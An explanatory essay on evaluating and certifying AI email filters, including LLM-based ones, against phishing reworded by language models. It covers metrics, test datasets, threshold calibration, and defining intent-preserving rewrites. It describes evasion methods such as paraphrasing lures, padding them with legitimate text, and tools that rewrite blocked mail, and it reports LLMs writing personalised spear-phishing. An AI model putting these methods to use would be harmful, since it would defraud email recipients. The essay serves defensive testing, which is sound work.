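# Testing and certifying AI email filters against phishing written by language models

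## What an email filter decides and what certifying it could mean

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as someone the reader trusts and tries to get the reader to do something harmful, such as typing a password into a fake login page, paying an invented invoice or opening an infected file. An email filter automatically delivers, flags or blocks each message before the reader sees it. Many filters now use machine learning, and some send the message to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and act on its output.

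Vendors and researchers usually report a filter's quality as the percentage of phishing messages it caught in some collection. That percentage has become harder to interpret, because a language model can reword any message in the collection within seconds without changing what the message asks for, and a filter that caught the original may miss the new version. Certifying a filter against rewording means stating, with some kind of backing, that it will still catch a message after it has been reworded. The backing can be much weaker or stronger, and the range of rewordings covered much narrower or wider, than the word "certified" suggests.

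### One message on its way through a filter

For example, an employee might receive an email that appears to come from the company's facilities office. According to the email, the employee's parking permit expires on Friday and takes a minute to renew on the linked page. The page is a copy of the company's login screen, and whoever built it collects the passwords people type there.

The filter usually checks the sender first. Domain owners can publish a list of the servers that may send mail in their name (the SPF standard) and can sign their messages cryptographically (DKIM). A third standard, DMARC, ties these checks to the address that the reader sees and lets domain owners specify what the receiving server should do when they fail. Together, the standards catch someone who forges the company's own domain, but not someone who owns a similar-looking domain and has set it up correctly, because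 that person's mail really does come from the domain it names. The parking email comes from such a domain, so it passes these checks.

The filter then checks the links. It looks up each address in lists of known phishing sites, and it may also check the domain's age or open the page in an isolated browser. The fake login page went up this morning and isn't on any list. Its domain is new, which is slightly suspicious, but many legitimate websites are new too.

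To judge an email's text, a typical classifier first turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that a neural network computes so that similar texts get similar numbers. A second, smaller model, trained on mail labelled as phishing or legitimate, then turns the embedding into a score. Alternatively, the filter prompts a language model to rate how suspicious the email looks and uses that rating as the score.

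Suppose the parking email has a combined score of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator has set the threshold at 0.60, and the filter flags any message that scores above it, so it moves the email to quarantine. The sender then has a language model reword every sentence but keeps the same link and fake login page. The new version scores 0.55 and reaches the inbox.

*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on phishing written by language models, divides the lure, the text of a phishing message, into four components. The pretext is the false situation or identity, here the facilities office and the expiring permit. The requested action is what the message tells the reader to do, here to log in. Persuasive cues, such as the Friday deadline and the promise that it takes only a minute, push the reader to comply. The fourth component is the link or attachment that makes the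 action possible. A rewrite can change the pretext and the cues a great deal and still be the same attack, or "intent-preserving", provided that it asks the same reader for the same harmful action. If the new text only reminds people that permits exist, it is no longer phishing, and a filter is right to let it through.

### Recall, misses and false alarms

Two rates describe a filter at a given threshold. Recall is the share of phishing messages it catches, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate messages it flags.

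*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, published by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues in February 2026, reports a test of a language model as the whole filter. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, the sender's address, subject and body of 381 emails, asked how likely each was to be suspicious, and set the threshold at 50%. The model caught 353 of the 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones, for a recall of 97.25%, a miss rate of 2.75% and a measured false positive rate of zero. Oddly, all ten misses were among the 53 everyday phishing emails taken from online databases, while the model caught every lure written by AI or by a human expert.

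OpenAI's GPT-4o did far worse on the same mail. Its average suspicion score was 32 for the AI-written lures that the researchers had sent to real people and 22 for legitimate mail. With the threshold at 50, it caught only 15% of those lures. A lower threshold would have caught more, but the two averages are so close that it would probably have flagged a good deal of legitimate mail too. Recall is therefore almost meaningless without the FPR at the same threshold. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is no substitute, because 95% of the messages in this test were phishing and a filter that flagged everything would have scored 95%.

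### What language models changed

The most careful measurement of how much malicious mail AI now writes is in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), a study done with the security company Barracuda on unsolicited and malicious mail from February 2022 to April 2025. Nobody can tell for certain from an email whether AI wrote it, so the researchers first ran their AI-text detectors on mail sent before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They assumed that people had written almost all of this mail and counted anything flagged as a false alarm, which showed them how far to trust the detectors on newer mail. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports the study's results. By April 2025, AI had written 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise, a fraud in which someone typically asks a senior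 employee for a wire transfer. Both figures exclude mail that slipped past Barracuda's filters, because the researchers had only the mail it had detected.

Some estimates are higher. Chen and colleagues cite an industry report in which 82.6% of phishing emails showed signs of AI use, and ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) reports the security company Kaseya's view that AI-written phishing became the default in 2025. This may well be true by now, but "signs of AI use" is a loose criterion, and without something like Hao's calibration it is hard to tell how many human-written messages also meet it.

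Attackers use language models in fairly mundane ways. Barracuda describes malicious email written by AI as more formal and less error-prone than malicious email written by people, but no more urgent. Some of the spam consisted of reworded variants of one message, apparently to find out which wording got past filters and drew clicks. This finding matters most for testing filters because it means attackers already use rewording outside the laboratory.

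Whether the new mail fools more people is a separate question, and the best-known experiment on it is easy to overinterpret. Heiding and colleagues sent one email each to 101 people recruited mostly around universities. Ordinary spam drew clicks from 12% of recipients, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI tool had researched and written on its own, and 56% when people could correct the tool's work. With about 25 people in each group, the true rate behind a measured 54% could be anywhere from roughly 35% to 70%. The comparison with the experts is also uneven, because the AI tool tailored each email to the recipient's own projects and interests, while the experts wrote a single email for a broad academic audience. A formatting accident also expanded the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who received those emails clicked, compared with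 about 38% for the other 13. The gap between ordinary spam and the other three groups is too large for these problems to explain, but AI and the experts may not be equally effective.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, which targeted 7,741 employees of a German university and separated fluency from personal detail.

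| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by a language model | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 4.1% |
| Personalised by a language model | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 24.2% |

Adding personal details raised the click rate in this study, at a cost of about three cents an email, but good prose alone did not. A researcher who spent seven minutes on each target achieved a higher rate still. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all four rates. It had also exempted the sending server from its spam filter, so the click rates measure what happens after a filter has failed, not how often it fails.

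Real campaigns lag well behind these experiments. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written lures based on public social media data with reported phishing from an industry blocklist. It found personalisation in 75–92% of the AI-written lures and in 8.6% of the real spear phishing, meaning phishing aimed at a particular person or organisation. Proofpoint's *2026* (2026), a blog post of 4 December from the email security company, is subtitled "The Year of AI Slop" and contrasts the hype about AI-assisted attackers with a "much sloppier" reality. According to Coker's *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (2026), Proofpoint's researcher Selena Larson told a conference in November that one fraud group's lures had been sophisticated but got worse after it adopted AI. The text often failed to match the subject line and the attachment, and sometimes there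 was no text at all. Yet in October The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) had presented the same company's account of AI-written mail that evades familiar signals, along with its product for catching it.

Both accounts can be true, since most criminals can be careless with AI while a few use it well. Breach statistics, at least up to 2025, fit the less alarming account. CIO Dive reported that Verizon's annual study of security incidents found that AI-generated text in malicious mail had doubled while the rate of successful phishing breaches stayed level. But testers still need to account for skilled attackers, because a filter has to handle their mail too. A sender can also get a better draft just by asking for one, or by using one of the tools that automatically rewrite blocked mail.

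### Detecting phishing is a different task from detecting AI

If so much malicious mail comes from language models, a filter could look for signs that a model wrote the message. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* tested 63 lures from GPT-4o on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and developed a detector based on writing style. Heiding and colleagues give the detector's accuracy as 96%. Before relying on a result like this, people need to know who wrote the legitimate mail in the test. If people wrote all of it, the detector may have learned to recognise machine prose rather than fraud.

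A filter that treats AI authorship as proof of phishing would flag legitimate office email, because honest people write with AI too. Barracuda's *The email Turing Test* (2024) notes that language models help senders who are working in a foreign language or are unsure of local business etiquette. The filter would also miss most business email compromise, the costliest fraud. Hao estimates that people wrote about 86% of it in April 2025, so even a perfect detector of AI text would have let that share through.

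Readers can't reliably use authorship as a clue either. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reports that participants in a Brigham Young University experiment correctly identified whether a human or an AI had written a message 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Certification should therefore establish that a filter catches harmful requests, whether a human or an AI wrote them.

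### The claim a tester would like to make

Write x for a phishing message that the filter catches, s(x) for its score and t for the threshold, so that the filter flags x when s(x) > t. Let A(x) be the set of permitted rewrites of x. The claim of robustness is then:

**for every x′ in A(x), s(x′) > t**

In other words, even the lowest-scoring rewrite in the set stays above the threshold. A single rewrite that scores below it disproves the claim, but failing to find one, even after a long search, proves the claim only if the search covered the whole set.

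The meaning of certification depends on how the tester defines A(x). One option is to allow a few word swaps from a fixed list of synonyms. This set is precisely defined and can be analyzed by computer, but it grows quickly. A 100-word email in which each word has five substitutes has about 20 million versions with up to three words changed. The set is also far too narrow, because a language model asked to reword the parking email will change nearly every sentence. Another option is to include every text whose embedding lies within some distance of the original's. This definition is still mathematically precise and allows for wholesale rewording, but embedding distance is only a proxy for whether two emails have the same intent. The region could easily include a genuine reminder about parking permits and exclude a cleverly disguised version of the lure.

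The tester wants A(x) to contain every intent-preserving rewrite, but no formula defines that set. People, or models acting as judges, have to decide case by case whether a text still asks for the same harmful action, and they will sometimes disagree.

Better definitions will not remove a further difficulty with the ideal set. Heiding and colleagues observe that a good phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intent. Some rewrite of the parking email is presumably word for word what the real facilities office would send. A filter that reads only the text must then either miss that rewrite or flag the office's own mail. The sender and link checks can tell the two apart, which is a reason to specify whether x means the text alone or the whole message with its headers and links.

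A filter that flags every email trivially satisfies the formula for any A(x). A robustness claim is therefore useful only alongside a false-positive rate, measured on the same filter at the same threshold.

### Three things that go by the name of certification

The most common form of certification is a measured test score. Someone runs the filter on a set of messages and reports the share it caught, and a commercial test laboratory may award a badge based on that score. Heiding's 353 out of 363 is an example. It describes performance on those 363 messages with that model and threshold, and applying it to other messages, models or thresholds is extrapolation.

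A statistical bound makes part of the extrapolation explicit. The tester names a source of messages, for instance the rewrites that a particular language model produces from a particular pool of lures, and draws a random sample from it. The tester then calculates an upper limit on the miss rate for the whole source at a stated confidence, such as "at most 3% missed, with 95% confidence". The same reasoning works for false positives. Claude raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate emails, but a filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail would still get through 18 such emails without an error about one time in twenty. The 95% upper limit on Claude's false positive rate is thus about 15%, and even that assumes that the 18 emails, which came from the researchers' own inboxes, were a random sample of the mail in question. A bound allows some misses by design, and it no longer applies when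 the source changes, for example when senders switch to a newer model or start to adapt their wording to the filter's verdicts.

A mathematical proof shows from the workings of the filter that no member of A(x) can score below the threshold, including members that nobody has written down. In its pure form, it involves no sampling of rewrites. Such a proof is a robustness certificate, and it is the only one of the three that establishes the formula as it stands. However, A(x) has to be a set that can be analyzed mathematically, which in practice means word swaps or regions of an embedding. If a sender rewrites the whole email, a proof about word swaps is still valid but does not apply.

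A certificate of this kind also covers only one message. After proving that no permitted rewrite of the parking email gets through, the tester needs a new proof for a fake invoice, and that attempt may fail. A guarantee for all phishing would require a definition of all phishing, and none exists. Researchers can instead report the share of test messages for which a proof succeeds. If it succeeds for 700 lures out of 1,000, the filter has a proven guarantee on those 700, each within its own A(x). To draw conclusions about next month's lures, the tester has to treat the 1,000 as a sample and use statistics.

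## Choosing the test mail and setting the false-alarm rate

Testing a filter requires a collection of phishing and a collection of legitimate mail. Phishing is fairly easy to get, because criminals send it to everyone and many recipients report it. The 2026 study *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, for example, draws on 3.8 million phishing emails that members of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, reported between June 2025 and June 2026. Legitimate mail is private, and privacy law may prevent a hospital or a bank from sharing any. Most published tests therefore use legitimate mail that is already public, much of it more than 15 years old.

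### The public collections

In *E-PhishGen*, Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 papers on phishing detection and found that the vast majority used the same eight collections of email. All eight are in English, and all but one consist mostly of mail from before 2010. They often label ordinary spam as phishing. The SpamAssassin collection, which researchers still use to test new detectors, includes an email offering a holiday package and a Pentium PC.

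| Collection | Contents | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| Nazario | Phishing gathered since 2004 | No legitimate mail |
| Enron | About 500,000 emails from 158 employees of an energy company that collapsed in 2001 | One company, very old; altered versions share its name |
| SpamAssassin | About 6,000 legitimate and spam emails from the early 2000s | Old; most spam isn't phishing |
| DataPhish 2025 | 3,075 phishing, spam and legitimate emails, each with three rewrites by language models | Few independent legitimate emails; phishing overlaps with Nazario |
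| E-PhishLLM | 16,616 invented emails in three languages, half of them phishing | One language model wrote everything, including the legitimate mail |

Nazario contains only phishing, so researchers have to pair it with legitimate mail from another source. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) combined 2,500 Nazario emails from 2015 onwards with 2,500 from Enron. A classifier could do well on such a set by learning to recognise Enron emails. In *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify which of six collections an email came from, with 97–98% accuracy. Their phishing classifiers also relied partly on dates, headers and other traces of the source.

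Classifiers that learn to recognize the source of their training mail do badly on mail from other sources. Pajola and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged messages that are phishing. A classifier trained on mail from CEAS, a 2008 spam-filtering competition, scored 0.98 on other CEAS mail but 0.57 on a version of Enron and 0.29 on Ling-Spam, which comes from an academic mailing list.

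To get newer mail without invading anyone's privacy, Pajola and colleagues built E-PhishLLM by having GPT-4o-mini invent companies and employees and then write each employee five legitimate and five phishing emails. Thirty volunteers rated its phishing 3.4 out of 5 for quality, compared with 2.7 for Nazario and about 1.5 for Enron and SpamAssassin. Classifiers trained on all eight older collections reached an F1 of at most 0.75 on the English part, where a filter that flagged every email would score about 0.69. The collection is useful for testing recall on modern lures, but an FPR measured on it applies only to office mail written by GPT-4o-mini.

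DataPhish contains real mail that Tóth, Bisztray and Dubniczky (2025), in *Constructing and Benchmarking*, gathered from work and personal accounts, along with some older public emails. They kept the sender, full link addresses and attachment names, which older collections often lack, and had several language models reword each message. Only about 950 of the originals are legitimate, and three quarters of the legitimate messages in the full set are machine rewrites of those. Testers also have to record which release they used, because later versions of the paper describe a regenerated dataset.

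Spam needs separate treatment in a phishing test because people disagree about what counts as spam, and including it with either the phishing or the legitimate mail makes the result hard to interpret. When Tóth and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort the original emails into phishing, spam and legitimate mail, it was right 67% of the time. Its F1 score was 0.94 for phishing and 0.21 for spam. Merging phishing and spam into one class raised accuracy only to 70%, so most of the errors must have been confusions between unwanted and legitimate mail.

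Wrong labels distort results most at low false-positive rates. If 1% of a supposedly legitimate collection is really phishing, a perfect filter will appear to have a 1% false-positive rate. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes an audit that found a "Nigerian prince" scam mislabelled in the training data.

The best legitimate mail for a test is recent mail from the organisation that will use the filter, checked by hand. The phishing should come from several sources and several language models, so that the filter can't pass by recognising one writer. It should also include more than plain text. Of the 2.9 million emails left in the Anti-Phishing Working Group data after cleaning, about 13% had attachments, including images, PDFs and calendar invitations. Collections of reported phishing leave out the phishing that nobody noticed. Synthetic pairs can fill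 some gaps. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) presents matched phishing and legitimate emails for a fictitious company, which makes it harder for a filter to pass by learning which topics are suspicious.

### Keeping an email and its rewrites together

Testers usually shuffle a collection of emails, train the filter on perhaps 70% of it and test on the rest. This works badly when the collection contains rewrites of the same email, because the filter may be tested on a message it has already seen in different words. If an email has three rewrites, the chance that all three stay out of the training set is about 0.3³, or 3%.

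Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) found this problem in an earlier version of *CyberCane*, their study of a phishing filter of the same name, which they designed for organisations with strict privacy rules. In their original random split of DataPhish, 2,211 of the 2,300 test emails (96%) had another version of the same email in the training set. The filter caught 99.7% of the phishing among these emails, but only 82.1% among the 89 that had no other version in the training set. The size of the gap is uncertain because 89 emails is a small sample, but the overall recall of 99.1% clearly depended heavily on the filter recognising familiar messages.

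To fix this, the researchers put each original, its rewrites and any near-copies into one group, and assigned whole groups to training, validation (the mail used to set the threshold) or testing. The 12,300 emails formed only 2,699 independent groups. The researchers also looked for copies across collections. About 600 of the 900 phishing emails in each DataPhish test set belonged to a family with a near-copy in the older training mail, mostly because DataPhish includes phishing that also appears in Nazario. They removed these emails before testing across collections.

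Grouping rewrites doesn't show how a filter handles a new kind of attack. A phishing tester can check this by keeping one kind, such as fake invoices, out of the training set. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a different text filter, which looks for instructions meant to hijack a language model. That filter scored 100% on a random split and 75.5% when most of the test attacks were of types missing from training.

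### Why a 1% threshold produced 20% false alarms

The main experiment in CyberCane concerns an organisation that has no labelled legitimate mail of its own and has to set its threshold on public mail. CyberCane trained three standard classifiers on phishing emails from Nazario and legitimate emails from SpamAssassin. The first used word frequencies, the second used embeddings, and the third compared each email's embedding with those of the most similar phishing and legitimate emails in the training set. CyberCane set each classifier's threshold so that 99% of the legitimate validation emails scored below it, allowing 1% false positives.

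On new mail from the same collections, the FPR was about 1%. On the legitimate mail in DataPhish, it was between 20.2% and 22.9%. The test sets were small, with about 190 legitimate originals in four versions each, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the best classifier was still 14.8%. A hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would have about 2,000 false alarms instead of the planned 100. Setting the threshold above the score of every legitimate validation email still left an FPR of at least 8.9%.

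The three classifiers could still tell phishing from legitimate mail. Given one phishing email and one legitimate email picked at random from DataPhish, each classifier scores the phishing email higher about 98% of the time. This probability is the AUROC, which measures ranking and doesn't depend on a threshold.

A classifier can rank legitimate mail below phishing and still raise false alarms if its threshold is set too low. Suppose legitimate SpamAssassin emails score up to 0.2 and phishing scores above 0.6, so the tester sets the threshold at 0.2. The classifier learned what legitimate mail looks like from one old collection, and an appointment reminder from 2025 looks less like that mail, so it scores 0.3. The filter flags the reminder even though it scores lower than the phishing.

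A good overall ranking doesn't guarantee high recall at a strict threshold. The embedding classifier caught 99.7% of phishing in the main experiment, but its actual false-positive rate (FPR) was 20.2%. When the researchers used the DataPhish labels to choose a threshold with a true FPR of 1%, it caught 65.7%. An organisation would need labelled mail to set that threshold, but the drop shows how much of the original recall came from flagging too much mail.

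The false-positive rate (FPR) depended heavily on the choice of calibration mail. The word-frequency classifier had an FPR of 8.8% with legitimate mail from CEAS and 71.7% with legitimate mail from Ling-Spam. For the embedding classifier, the rates were 10.6% and 93.6%. Statistical methods can guarantee an FPR, but the usual ones require the calibration mail and the future mail to come from the same source.

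Others have found similar failures. Gutierrez, Villegas-Ch and Govea's *Cross-model evaluation of phishing detectors against LLM-generated emails* (2026) tested classifiers that separate machine-written phishing from human-written phishing. The classifiers lost 28 points of F1 on an unfamiliar language model's output, although the AUROC stayed above 0.96. Resetting the threshold with some of the new model's mail reduced the loss to four points. A threshold can also end up too high. In one test, *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications* (2026) held out each source in turn, and the classifier caught 29% of the emails from Nazario, all of which are malicious.

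Some filters lose less performance when the source of the mail changes. In *AURA*, Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026) combined link and text analysis, and F1, averaged over the two classes, fell only from 0.986 to 0.950 and 0.944 on two held-out collections built from spam traps. However, spam traps receive little ordinary correspondence, so these collections can show whether recall holds up but are of little use for estimating false alarms in an office.

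### Scoring by similarity to known phishing

CyberCane's solution is to keep legitimate mail out of the score. It stores embeddings of known phishing emails and measures how similar a new email is to them. If σ₁ is the similarity to the closest match and σ̄ is the average over the closest three, the main part of the score is:

**n = 0.65σ₁ + 0.35σ̄**

For similarities of 0.80, 0.74 and 0.68, n is about 0.78. Simple rules about links, urgent language and requests for passwords can raise the score but never lower it. Legitimate mail is used only to set the threshold, on the assumption that phishing campaigns reach many organisations and look similar everywhere, while legitimate mail differs between workplaces.

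With the threshold set on SpamAssassin, CyberCane had a recall of 86.4% on DataPhish and an FPR of 5.4%, a large improvement on 20% but still more than five times the budget. The same kind of scoring with word frequencies instead of embeddings gave an FPR of 4.5% and a recall of 79.8%, so the phishing-only score accounts for the drop in false alarms, while embeddings help preserve recall. The method still depends on reasonable calibration mail, since the FPR was 1.4% when the threshold was set on CEAS and 26.9% when it was set on Ling-Spam.

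An organisation that can label some of its own legitimate mail has a better option. When training, calibration and test mail all came from DataPhish, the ordinary embedding classifier caught 93.6% of phishing at an FPR of 1.6%, while CyberCane caught 87.0% at an FPR of 1.4%. Unlabelled mail can also help. The researchers split the scores of unlabelled mail statistically into a low and a high group and treated the low group as legitimate. This cut CyberCane's FPR to 0.3%, but recall fell to 62%.

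Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose language model with no phishing-specific training, also did better than CyberCane, catching 83.7% of DataPhish phishing at an FPR of 0.2%. But it took 4.6 seconds per email, compared with 0.2 seconds for CyberCane running locally, and the researchers had to send it the text of each email with personal details removed. FPRs can be much higher with other models or kinds of message. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (Lu et al., 2026) reports rates of up to 60.2% for language models tested on mobile messages.

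### What happened when language models reworded the phishing

Hakim and colleagues also tested whether filters have lower recall on emails rewritten by language models. They trained and calibrated each filter on human-written DataPhish emails, then tested it on machine rewrites of different originals. As a control, they ran the same test on human-written emails. They drew legitimate mail from the same distribution throughout and allowed a false-positive rate of up to 1%.

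| Filter | Recall, human-written | Recall, machine rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding classifier | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| CyberCane | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| Similarity to known phishing, word frequencies only | 44.0% | 27.2% |

Recall fell only for the filter that detected known phishing by its wording. No filter's FPR rose above 1.2%, so the 20% FPR in the main experiment came from the change in legitimate mail, not from machine-written attacks.

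The claim in the paper's abstract that rewriting by language models "does not evade embedding-based detectors" is too broad. The researchers told the models to preserve meaning and to leave links, names, dates and numbers unchanged. They did not ask the models to avoid detection, and the models got no feedback from the filters. CyberCane's privacy step also kept link domains and brand names, so those clues remained available. The result applies to ordinary paraphrases, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not tested attacks that adapt to CyberCane's index.

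### How many flags are right

Even a false-positive rate of 1% produces a lot of false alarms when phishing is rare. If an organisation receives 100,000 emails, of which 0.5% are phishing, a filter with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% would catch 475 phishing emails and wrongly flag 995 legitimate ones.

| | Number of emails | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 500 | 475 |
| Legitimate | 99,500 | 995 |

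The filter flags 1,470 emails, and 475 of them are phishing, so its precision is about 32%. In general, if π is the share of mail that is phishing, R the recall and F the FPR:

**precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)**

In this example, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.48% for half the flags to be right. At an FPR of 20%, the filter would raise 19,900 false alarms, and only about one flag in 43 would be right. But on a test set that is half phishing, a filter with 95% recall and a 1% FPR has a precision of 99%. Precision and F1 from balanced collections such as E-PhishLLM are therefore poor guides to how a filter will perform in a real inbox.

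The number of flags staff can check may also limit the choice of threshold. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan found that classifiers trained on mail with a high share of phishing kept their recall at a fixed threshold, but lost much of it under a cap on the number of alerts. A tester should measure recall at a threshold that produces no more flags than the organisation's staff can check.

### Robustness and false alarms

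A filter that flagged every message would catch all phishing however it was worded, but it would be useless, and some real filters come close to this. The embedding classifier calibrated on Ling-Spam caught 100.0% of DataPhish phishing but also flagged 93.6% of legitimate mail. It would probably pass almost any rewording test that reported only recall.

Another CyberCane experiment shows the effect of the threshold more precisely. The researchers added an equal length of legitimate text to each phishing email, which makes its embedding less similar to known phishing. They then compared the same scores with each of the three thresholds they had set on different legitimate mail.

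| Mail used to set the threshold | FPR | Recall, original phishing | Recall, padded phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEAS | 1.4% | 78.4% | 24.9% |
| SpamAssassin | 5.4% | 86.4% | 51.7% |
| Ling-Spam | 26.9% | 94.7% | 85.4% |

The filter calibrated on Ling-Spam looks better in the last column because it flags more mail of every kind, not because it has a much better defence against padding.

The researchers improved detection by scoring each email in segments of about 500 characters and using the highest score. With a CEAS threshold, recall on the padded phishing rose from 24.9% to 64.1%, while the false-positive rate fell slightly, from 1.4% to 1.2%.

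## Rewriting a phishing email and checking that its intent survives

Padding a phishing email with legitimate text leaves the lure intact, so the result is still phishing. But when a language model rewords the lure itself, it may drop the link or the instruction to log in, and the email may no longer be phishing. A test that counts every delivered rewrite as a miss would then wrongly penalize the filter. Testers therefore have to define what a rewrite must keep and check that each one keeps it.

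### What a rewrite must keep

A rewrite preserves the intent of a lure if four things stay the same: the requested action, the intended reader, what the attacker gains, and a working route to that gain, such as a link or a reply address. In the parking email, the action is logging in, the reader is an employee, the gain is the employee's password and the route is the link to the fake login page. If I(x) stands for these four facts about a message x, the set of permitted rewrites in the robustness claim is:

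**A(x) = {x′ : I(x′) = I(x)}**

A rewrite can change a phishing email's wording, order, tone, length and pretext without changing the attack. A message about a locked payroll account is still the same attack as the original if it sends the same employee to the same fake login page. Asking the employee to phone a number instead makes it a different attack, even if nine of its ten sentences match the original.

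In *DIDECO*, Popovic, Riquet and colleagues (2026) made a similar distinction when they annotated 220 spear-phishing emails written by language models. Their 20 categories separate explicit intents (what the email requests) from implicit ones (how it gets the reader to comply). Six trained annotators assigned 2,162 labels, almost ten per email.

The request can be implicit. An email that only mentions new parking rules but links to the fake login page can do the same harm, because the password form is on that page. A sensible rule is to accept a rewrite if the text gives the reader some reason to open the link and the link still leads to the harmful page.

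A rewrite can also preserve a phishing email's intent but make it less persuasive. In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o tone down the pressure in phishing emails and leave out sums of money, while still asking for the same information. A fake account notice loses little from this. But one of their two collections consisted mainly of scams that offer the reader a fortune, and such an email may be much less persuasive without the fortune. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that most studies assess whether AI-written lures look plausible, while few measure whether people click, disclose anything or pay.

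The original email's label needs checking too. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, a later version of the DataPhish paper, Tóth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) made six rewrites of each email and gave them all the original's label. One language model classified a "phishing" email from the Nazario collection and all six of its rewrites as legitimate. The team investigated and found that the email was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, so one wrong label had produced seven apparent misses.

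### From changed letters to a new message

Rewrites range from a single changed letter to a completely new email.

| Kind of change | Example with the parking email | Main risk to the intent |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits | A misspelling of "permit" | Small, if readers can still guess the word |
| Synonym swaps | "Extend" instead of "renew" | A poor synonym garbles the request |
| Sentence paraphrase | Each sentence reworded in place | An instruction becomes a remark |
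| Free rewriting | New order, length and tone, same permit story | The request or the link drops out |
| New message, same aim | A payroll story with the same fake login page | The action, reader or gain changes unnoticed |

Most proofs of robustness cover only character edits and synonym swaps, but a sender with a language model is more likely to rewrite the email freely or write a new one.

Tests with similar descriptions can fall at different points on this scale. *PiMRef* (2025) describes a test in which a language model reorders the parts of a phishing email and moves the link, but keeps the claimed sender, the recipient's details and the link address. Tóth's rewrites vary much more, with three lengths ranging from 4–8 sentences to 25–40 and either a well-known organisation or an invented one, so the sender and the link can change along with the text. A filter's recall on one of these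 sets is a poor guide to its recall on the other, and readers can't tell which kind of rewrite was used if a report mentions only "paraphrased phishing".

### Do altered texts keep their meaning?

Researchers trying to fool text classifiers borrowed an idea from image recognition, where an attacker can alter a picture too slightly for anyone to notice. Any change to a text is visible, so they usually settled for swapping a few words. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questioned whether small changes were a realistic security threat. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argued that for text they mostly aren't a realistic threat. A spammer wants to get past the filter and get the message across, and has no reason to care how much of the original wording is left. They rank preserving the harmful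 meaning as a first priority for an attacker, and small changes and good prose as secondary. As an example of a bad word swap, they cite an attack that replaced "toaster" with "wassailer".

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) had people rate whether two well-known word-swapping attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews preserved the reviews' meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One swap replaced "riveting" with "baffling" in a film review. The two attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the minimum average of 4 that the researchers proposed.

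*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a larger study, with 378 participants and nine word-swapping attacks. Participants disagreed with the original positive or negative label for 28% of the altered reviews, but also for 11% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points. For two of the attacks, participants gave the original label only 55% of the time, which is close to chance. For four others, they gave it about as often as they did for unaltered reviews. The number of swapped words had no measurable effect on whether participants gave the original label, so limiting that number doesn't guarantee that a text keeps its label.

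The 28% comes from reviews of at most 50 words and is not an estimate for phishing. A single adjective can reverse a review, whereas a request to log in usually takes up a whole sentence and may come with a button. A more useful finding for phishing tests is that participants rated two of the attacks almost the same for preserving meaning (2.09 and 2.07 out of 4) but gave the original label to 87% of the texts from one and 71% of those from the other. A tester who wants to know whether a lure still makes its request should ask about the request, because a general question about meaning may get a different answer.

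### What each check catches and misses

The simplest check compares names, link addresses, reply addresses, phone numbers and attachments before and after rewriting. It catches rewrites that lose the link or contact details the attack needs, which is a common fault. When Tóth and colleagues had models fill in missing links in old emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 often wrote a placeholder instead of an address. But the check would accept a warning about the parking scam that quotes the fake link, and reject a valid rewrite that uses a different fake domain.

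Embedding similarity compares the whole text. The usual measure is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. It can easily overlook a missing request. As a simplified model, suppose that an email's embedding is the average of the embeddings of its n sentences, all equally long, and that any two of them have a similarity of c. Deleting one sentence then gives an email whose similarity to the original is:

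**√[ (n − 1)(1 + (n − 1)c) / ( n(1 + (n − 2)c) ) ]**

With ten sentences and c = 0.5, this is 0.995. The deleted sentence could be the only one that asks the reader to log in. Real embedding models don't simply average sentences, but they have to represent the topic, names and tone of the whole email, and deleting one sentence leaves most of that unchanged.

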